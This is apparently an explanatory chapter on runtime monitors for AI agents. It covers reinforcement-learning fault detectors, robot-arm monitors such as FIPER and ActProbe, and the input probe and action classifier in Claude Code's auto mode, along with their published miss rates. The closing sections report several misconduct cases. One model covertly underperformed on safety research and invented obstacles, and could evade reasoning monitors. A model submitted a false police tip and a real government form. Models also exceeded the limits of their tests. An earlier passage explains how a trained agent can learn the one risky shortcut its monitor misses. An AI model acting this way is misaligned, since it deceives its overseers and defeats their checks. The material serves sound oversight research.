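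A broader comparison, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), shows which faults remain hard to detect. It tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The researchers ran 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through the episode. The table gives the best detector's results for six of these faults. The last column is the share of normal steps that raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the steps after the fault begins.

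| Fault | AUROC | Normal steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control that sticks | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements that gradually become larger | 0.869 | 49% |
| Late observations | 0.697 | 85% |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

A late observation is a normal state from an earlier moment, so it looks fine by itself. The researchers added the delay to recordings after the flight. If the delay had happened during the flight, the agent would have acted on the old positions, and its flight path might have shown the fault more clearly.

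The main engine's score is low partly because every step after the fault starts counts as abnormal, even when the engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. If the engine fired in 30% of those steps, a detector that recognised the firing steps perfectly and the others only by chance would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Normal episodes also change as they proceed, which can make a detector look better than it is. For example, a spacecraft high above the ground moves differently from one about to land. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after the fault with those before it. This fell to 0.539 when they compared steps at the same point in episodes with and without the fault, because the detector had mostly been responding to elapsed time.

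The detector with the best AUROC can still raise its alarm late. On average over nine faults, the one-step detector of Haider and colleagues had the best AUROC, but it raised its alarm 272 steps after the fault began, out of 334 available. The alarm threshold was the highest score from a set of normal data, and the detector never raised an alarm under the main-engine fault. These results come from one policy and one simple simulator.

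Simpler detectors may be enough for many such tests. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data, and it matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 1/600 of the computation. The faults in common tests may explain this result as much as the detector does, because a fault that shifts an episode's average is easy to find.

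### The missing evidence from blocked actions

An engineer can mark the correct corners on a rejected runway image the next day, because the image stays in the log. But when a monitor stops a robot from entering an aisle, nobody finds out whether the robot would have hit someone.

Suppose a monitor blocks 60 of 1,000 actions and allows two harmful ones. Of the 60 blocked actions, 10 would have caused harm. The log shows two accidents and 60 interventions. The log would look the same if all 60 blocked actions had been dangerous, so the operator can't calculate the monitor's precision from it. Retraining the monitor on the log doesn't help, because the log contains outcomes only for actions that the old monitor allowed.

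How much this matters depends on the monitor. A stopping-distance rule needs no collision to confirm it, since engineers can check the speed, the brakes and the measured gap separately. A monitor that has learned from past failures depends much more on outcomes. Its developers have three main ways to obtain them:

- They can let the monitor run without the power to intervene. This reveals both false alarms and missed errors, but it gives up the protection.
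- They can let a small random share of blocked actions go ahead where the possible harm is slight. If 45 out of 50 such actions turn out harmless, about nine in ten alarms of that kind are false.
- They can use a simulator. Mittag and colleagues ran episodes with and without a fault from the same random starting point, and engineers could compare a blocked action with its replacement in the same way. The answer is only as good as the simulator.

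When people act on a prediction, they can also remove the evidence of whether it was right, as when nurses prevent a hospital stay that a model predicted. The evidence is therefore lost because of the intervention, whether the system outputs an action or a prediction.

### Stopping is also an action

A program that sorts photographs can leave a doubtful one for a person to sort, but an agent has no such neutral option because doing nothing also has consequences. In the spacecraft simulator, one of the four actions is to do nothing, which leaves the engines off and lets the craft fall. Haider and colleagues (2024) note that doing nothing is an adequate fallback in some applications and that others need a more sophisticated policy.

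An action monitor should therefore compare the proposed action with its replacement:

block *a* only if risk(fallback) < risk(*a*)

If staying in lane carries a 2% risk of a collision and stopping on the motorway carries 5%, a monitor with a fixed limit of 1% would reject staying in lane and choose the more dangerous option. Accordingly, Or lists five possible decisions instead of two: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the case to someone else.

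Withholding an answer is no longer a neutral choice once other components depend on the classifier. If an aircraft's runway detector gives no answer, the aircraft keeps flying and its autopilot still needs a position from another source.

### Learning around the monitor

If a monitor is active during reinforcement learning, the actions it blocks earn little reward, so the agent learns to choose other actions. This is useful when those actions are safe, but training also favours harmful actions that the monitor fails to recognise if they earn reward.

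Suppose a robot could take 20 risky shortcuts that save time, and the monitor detects 19 of them. If the robot chose among them at random, the monitor would stop it 95% of the time. But training rewards only the shortcut that the monitor misses, so the trained robot may use only that one, and the monitor would then catch none of its risky choices. The detection rate measured before training would no longer apply. The robot could also learn to avoid safe actions that cause false alarms, which would make the monitor look more precise even though it had not improved.

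A shield can block every action that is unsafe in its model. But the agent can still learn actions that are safe in the model and harmful in the real world, if those actions earn more reward.

This argument follows from how training works. The detection experiments described above don't test it, because they used policies that had finished training. Haider and colleagues explicitly assume in their 2024 paper that developers freeze the policy before deployment. A frozen agent can't adapt to a monitor any more than a fixed classifier can. But developers could teach a classifier to appear confident by penalising it for every rejection. So adaptation depends on whether the monitor's verdicts influence training, and it can start again when developers retrain a model on data from monitored operation.

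### Is an action monitor just an input monitor?

A deterministic policy π without memory always chooses the same action in the same state. The action is then a function of the input, and so is any verdict on it:

*V*(*s*, π(*s*)) = *W*(*s*)

Here *V* is an action monitor's verdict on the state *s* and the action, and *W* is the verdict of a monitor that reads only the state. So for every action monitor, some input monitor gives the same verdicts. SMARLA comes close to this case, because Zolfagharian and colleagues assume a deterministic policy and their monitor reads Q-values, which are functions of the state.

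The equation is correct, but *W* has the policy built into it. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 14 metres ahead, *W* has to accept that state for a policy that brakes and reject it for one that holds its speed. If the developers retrain the policy, they need a new *W* but can keep *V*. *W* may also be much harder to learn from examples, because it has to reproduce both the policy's choice and its consequences. The equation also assumes that both monitors have the same information. An action monitor with its own laser scanner can reject an action because of an obstacle that doesn't appear in the policy's input.

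Many current robot policies don't meet the conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that use several past observations and draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. Given the same view of a table, such a policy may reach for any of three objects, or grasp one from the side or from above. A monitor that reads only the observations can estimate the average risk of the policy's possible actions, but it can't determine which action the policy has just drawn.

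Whether an action is safe depends on the state in which it is taken. A monitor cannot judge a command to turn the wheel by ten degrees, for example, without the car's position. Action monitors therefore nearly always judge the action and the state together.

### Open and closed loops

A runway detector is trained on labelled images by supervised learning. Once it is connected to an autopilot, an error in locating a runway corner changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next image. Ross and colleagues studied agents that were also trained by supervised learning, in their case to predict an expert's actions. The agents' errors compound because their outputs affect their later inputs.

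One mistake can lead to more even when a model has no physical surroundings to act on. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. The model is wrong once in a thousand times when it receives the correct previous item, which would average 0.1 mistakes in a sequence of 100. It can average 4.7 mistakes when it receives its own previous prediction instead.

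In reinforcement learning, a program's actions don't always affect its later inputs. For example, a program may learn from clicks which advertisement to show each of many unrelated visitors. It takes actions and receives rewards, but its choice for one visitor doesn't affect who comes next, so its errors add up but don't compound.

Errors can compound only in a closed loop, where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Testing the dynamics also requires a closed loop, because the monitor has to compare each action with its effect on the next state. But not every difference between judging an action and judging an input depends on a closed loop. The advertising program works in an open loop, where outputs don't affect later inputs, but blocking an advertisement still removes the evidence of whether the visitor would have clicked on it.

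How engineers should test a detector depends on how it will be used as well as how it was trained. A test on separate photographs can be enough for a detector that sorts an archive. If the same detector steers an aircraft, engineers also have to test it and its monitor over whole approaches, because each error affects the images that follow.

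## Robot arms and coding agents monitored on both sides

Some monitors check both what an agent observes and what it is about to do. For robot arms, researchers have compared these two kinds of evidence on the same recorded episodes, which shows how much each one adds. Monitors can also check both for coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands. Most published figures on coding-agent monitors come from the companies that make the agents.

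### FIPER: an alarm only when two scores agree

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, for robots that have learned a task from demonstrations and draw their movements from a learned distribution. Such a robot predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carries out the first part and then predicts a new chunk. In one task, a chunk has 16 steps, and the robot carries out the first eight before predicting again.

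FIPER scores observations by random network distillation, which measures novelty with two networks:

1. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns every input into a list of numbers, which have no meaning in themselves.
2. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's numbers on observations from successful episodes.
3. During operation, the score is the distance between the two outputs.

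With *g* for the target, *f* for the predictor and *o* for the observation,

score = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

If the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor outputs (0.3, −1.1), the score is 0.1. If the predictor wasn't trained on similar observations and outputs (0.9, −0.4), the score is 1. Both networks take the policy's internal features as input instead of the raw camera image. These features omit much of the visual detail that doesn't matter for the task, and the monitor worked much better with them.

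FIPER scores actions by how much the policy's predictions scatter. For each observation, it draws between 30 and 256 possible chunks from the policy. It divides the space around the robot into cells and, for each future step in the chunk, computes the entropy from the share of chunks that place the gripper in each cell. The score is the sum of these entropies. If half of the chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with each half in a single cell, the entropy for that step is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the chunks spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, even though the policy is only choosing between two good routes.

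An earlier method, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks of predicted actions. It can mistake the robot's choice between two routes for a fault, because the predictions include both routes before the robot commits to one and only that route afterwards. In tests by Römer and colleagues, STAC caught 52% of the failures.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar observation, and its predictions may scatter briefly even in a good run. Requiring both signs is meant to prevent alarms in these cases. The researchers set the thresholds using only successful episodes, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real-robot task.

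### What the second score adds

The three simulated tasks were sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. The real-robot tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the test episodes included blocks of other sizes, targets in new places and a rope turned about its own axis, which changes how it bends.

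In the next table, accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A monitor that always or never raised an alarm would score 0.5. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a fraction of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm when | Accuracy | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
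| the observation score is high | 0.67 | 89% | 45% | 0.18 |
| the action score is high | 0.74 | 92% | 56% | 0.25 |
| both are high | 0.78 | 92% | 65% | 0.30 |
| either is high | 0.53 | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

Waiting for both scores makes the monitor more accurate but slower. Römer and colleagues also use a measure that rewards early alarms by counting a failure caught at time *t* as 1 − *t* instead of 1. On this measure, FIPER gets 0.65 and the action score alone gets 0.63, so the delay cancels about half of the accuracy gain.

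The bottom two rows also show that the scores contribute unevenly. At the thresholds used there, 95% of successful runs set off at least one score, and 35% set off both at once, so the two false-alarm rates must add up to at least 130%. The action score alone gave false alarms in 44% of successful runs with a similar window, which leaves roughly 86% for the observation score. At this setting, the observation score is high in most runs, whether they succeed or fail, and the action score does most to distinguish the two.

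The results for each task point the same way.

| Task | Test episodes | Accuracy, observations | Accuracy, actions | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing the T-shape | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding the rope | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing the chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Adding observations to actions made almost no difference on the 1,500 simulated episodes. Four-fifths of the average gain comes from the chair task, where the share of successful runs without an alarm rose from 60% to 93%. That task had only 20 test episodes, about two-thirds of them successful, so the rise amounts to roughly four runs. The evidence for adding actions to observations is much stronger, since the combination beat the observation score on all five tasks.

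The researchers compared three types of threshold for the combined monitor, each at target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, and averaged the results. The type with the best results has no guarantee on false alarms.

| Threshold | Guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one value for the whole episode | yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| a band around the average course of the score | yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
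| a separate limit for every moment | no | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

Both guaranteed thresholds come from conformal calibration on whole episodes. The third type treats every moment separately, so its false alarms accumulate over the episode. Even the guaranteed types had false-alarm rates above 10%, because the guarantee covers successful runs under normal conditions and many test runs took place under altered ones. The researchers also trained the novelty score on the same episodes that set the thresholds, which violates an assumption of the proof.

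The figures are probably also optimistic because the researchers chose the window length, from 1 to 50 decisions, and the type of threshold that worked best on the five tasks they report. A developer with a new robot would have to choose these settings in advance. The researchers tuned the competing methods the same way, so this affects the ranking less than the figures.

How much accuracy to give up for speed depends on the task. Römer and colleagues suggest that a surgical assistant may need the earliest possible warning, even with more false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object often does no harm, while a person has to check every alarm. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold can therefore be the better rule near people, preferably with the stricter threshold that stays the same throughout the episode. With that threshold, the rule caught 93% of the failures and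 raised no alarm in 43% of the successful runs.

### Actions alone, or internal features alone

Since the action score does so much of the work, a monitor might need nothing else. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, test this with two numbers that they compute from the robot's ordinary output, without drawing dozens of extra chunks. The first is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. Suppose the old chunk placed the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps. If the new chunk says 10, 12 and 15, the result is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. If it says 6, 9 and 11, the result is (16 + 9 + 9)/3 = 11.3, which means that the policy has changed its plan considerably. The second number is the overall size of the commands in the chunk:

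size = √(Σ *a*ᵢ²)

Here the *a*ᵢ are all the command values in the chunk. Movements tend to be small and smooth during normal progress, and oversized corrections often come before a failure.

ActProbe feeds both numbers and the elapsed time into a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. The network also receives a numerical summary of the written task description. It learns from up to 50 episodes per task, each labelled a success or failure, whereas FIPER learns only from successes.

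SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a similar detector on the policy's internal features, which the maker of a closed model may not provide access to. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE's published code on their own episodes. The table gives the average AUROC when the detectors could use only the first quarter of each run. The first column of figures covers five combinations of policy and simulator, and the second covers the four that had tasks left over for testing.

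| Detector | What it reads | Tasks it trained on | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | actions | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, each step separately | internal features | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| SAFE, with a memory | internal features | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbours | internal features | 0.67 | 0.53 |

On familiar tasks, monitoring the robot's actions works about as well as monitoring the model's internal features. On new tasks, SAFE, which uses the features, loses much of its advantage over chance. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the features mixing the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour. A detector trained on a few kitchens can learn what those kitchens look like. Abrupt changes in the robot's planned actions depend less on the particular task.

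The ActProbe paper also compares ActProbe with its own version of FIPER, using one policy in a kitchen simulator. ActProbe scored 0.697 on familiar tasks and 0.721 on new ones, compared with 0.670 and 0.710 for FIPER. ActProbe's labelled failures therefore gave only a small improvement. Its main practical advantage may be lower computing overhead, since it adds about 3 milliseconds per decision and never has to rerun the policy.

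Results over complete episodes overstate how well a monitor can give early warning. For one policy, ActProbe's AUROC rose from 0.765 after a quarter of the run to 0.980 at the end. By then, the length of an attempt alone is enough to identify a failure, as in the *RESCUE* data.

ActProbe did badly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained it in simulation and applied it to recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton, with 12 attempts each. It classified six of the pear attempts and five of the carton attempts correctly, while SAFE classified two and three correctly. In any set of 12 attempts, either always raising an alarm or never raising one is correct at least six times, so ActProbe had no useful accuracy here. Its threshold also came from simulation, and a few successful runs of the real robot might have improved it.

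During reinforcement learning in the simulator, the same detector ended attempts that looked hopeless and started new ones, and the robot reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps. A false alarm there wastes only one simulated attempt, so even a mediocre monitor can be useful. Because the policy kept changing during training, the researchers retrained the detector after every update.

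### Two checks in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks on what the agent reads and what it is about to do.

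On the input side, a probe scans files, web pages and command results before the agent receives them. It looks for planted instructions, such as one on a web page to download and run a program. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text but still passes the text to the agent.

On the action side, auto mode sorts actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read or search, and actions that narrow rules set by the user allow, go ahead.
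- Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
- A classifier checks everything else before it happens, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier is itself a language model, with written rules about what to block. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the result is to block, it examines the case again with step-by-step reasoning. If the result is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

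In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps instructions planted in the content away from the classifier. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

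Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and the content made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went too far. With the actions alone, it missed the fewest of these, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because whether an action is acceptable depends partly on the user's messages.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions.

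| Actions | Number | Error | First answer only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| real actions that went too far | 52 | allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone noticed it later, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to recognise.

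Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way after a block, so a false block usually leads to one retry rather than a failed task.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests the same problem. Its test set has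 40 situations, each with four states of authorisation, so a guard can't succeed by recognising dangerous operations alone.

The classifier did much worse in a test of doubtful permissions. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about operating software systems. Such scenarios are presumably rarer in ordinary work, so 81% is not an estimate of the everyday rate. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. These edits can be undone, but a settings file inside a project can control a live system, so an edit can do damage before anyone reverses it.

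### Auto mode against human approvers

A monitor that misses one dangerous action in six may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

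| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

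Asking a person as well would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, a lower rate than on the rest. These commands were apparently hard for people to catch too, or came up when the testers had stopped reading.

The testers in the experiment had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer in charge of a live database would probably be more careful than they were. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%, and it doesn't measure how many harmless commands either side would have blocked.

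Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode didn't necessarily cause the difference.

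The same post describes a test of planted instructions, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without any of auto mode's checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how much the probe and the classifier add.

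Since the first design, Anthropic has given the classifier information about whether an upload's destination is public or private and which unsaved changes a command would discard. With these and other changes, its miss rate on artificial attacks by an outside testing company fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When one alarm should be enough

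FIPER requires two signs of trouble because novelty alone is a weak reason to stop a robot. Auto mode's classifier can block an action even if the probe found nothing, because an action such as deleting a shared database without permission is wrong however ordinary the preceding text was.

For language models, a second monitor can also help in cases the first was not trained on. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, with detectors of unfamiliar conversations. The system raises an alarm if either type of monitor flags a conversation.

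Testing this fairly is difficult because existing guard models have already seen most known kinds of failure. The researchers so trained their own guards on data that excluded seven kinds, including extreme flattery and lies about tool use. For instance, every call to an outside program succeeds in the training data, but in one test set a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard that has learned to treat all calls as safe accepts this conversation, but a novelty detector can react to the unfamiliar error message.

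The guard alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding two novelty detectors, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and one on how well a language model predicts the text, raised this to 45%. Using a guard with 20 times as many parameters instead improved detection less. But a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language can also look novel to the detectors. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such cases to the training data once they turn up.

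### What a check on single actions leaves out

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes the best-known case. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

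Anthropic discovered the false tip only on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

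A check before the submission could have caught this one, because the form itself contained the evidence that a statement was false, since a language model can't have seen anyone in the area. But the check would have needed access to the text typed earlier as well as the final click, and a rule against false statements to outsiders. A classifier that looked only for actions the user had forbidden would have missed the problem, because there were none.

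In other cases, whether a click was a mistake depended on the page the model was on. Search Engine Journal describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the last step, but it pressed the button because it expected one more confirmation page. A monitor that receives the agent's actions but not the pages may be unable to tell a harmless click from a mistaken one, so the restriction that protects auto mode's classifier from planted instructions would be a disadvantage here.

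A monitor also has to be running. In earlier incidents that Anthropic traced back to April 2026, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company uses for released products. The problem was discovered only in July, in a review of the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, since added to the company's tests, that checks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is much harsher than auto mode's, but interrupting a test does less harm than interrupting a customer's work. After the October findings, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

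Poor work is harder to detect than a forbidden action. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

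Auto mode's classifier would probably also miss an agent that abandons a working solution and invents obstacles, because the classifier is designed to prevent damage. The agent's edits to files inside its own project skip the classifier, which also doesn't receive the explanations where the invented obstacles appear. Even a monitor with access to everything would find only permitted actions, because the fault is in the work the agent didn't do. A monitor of the model's written reasoning might detect the motive, although OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra models could evade such monitors when instructed to.

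Monitoring longer records of an agent's actions helps with some of these problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access to the model, OpenAI added monitoring of its whole sequence of actions. This kind of monitor can detect that an agent has discarded a working solution, or that several individually harmless steps are harmful together. But to detect that a result is worse than it should be, the monitor also needs an estimate of what the agent could have achieved.

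OpenAI had that information because it gave the model the same kind of work under two descriptions. As with drift monitoring, the difference between 10% and 16% can be seen only across many cases, and someone has to prepare and grade the matching tasks. If the graded items were independent, a team would need about 490 under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size with a test at the 5% level.
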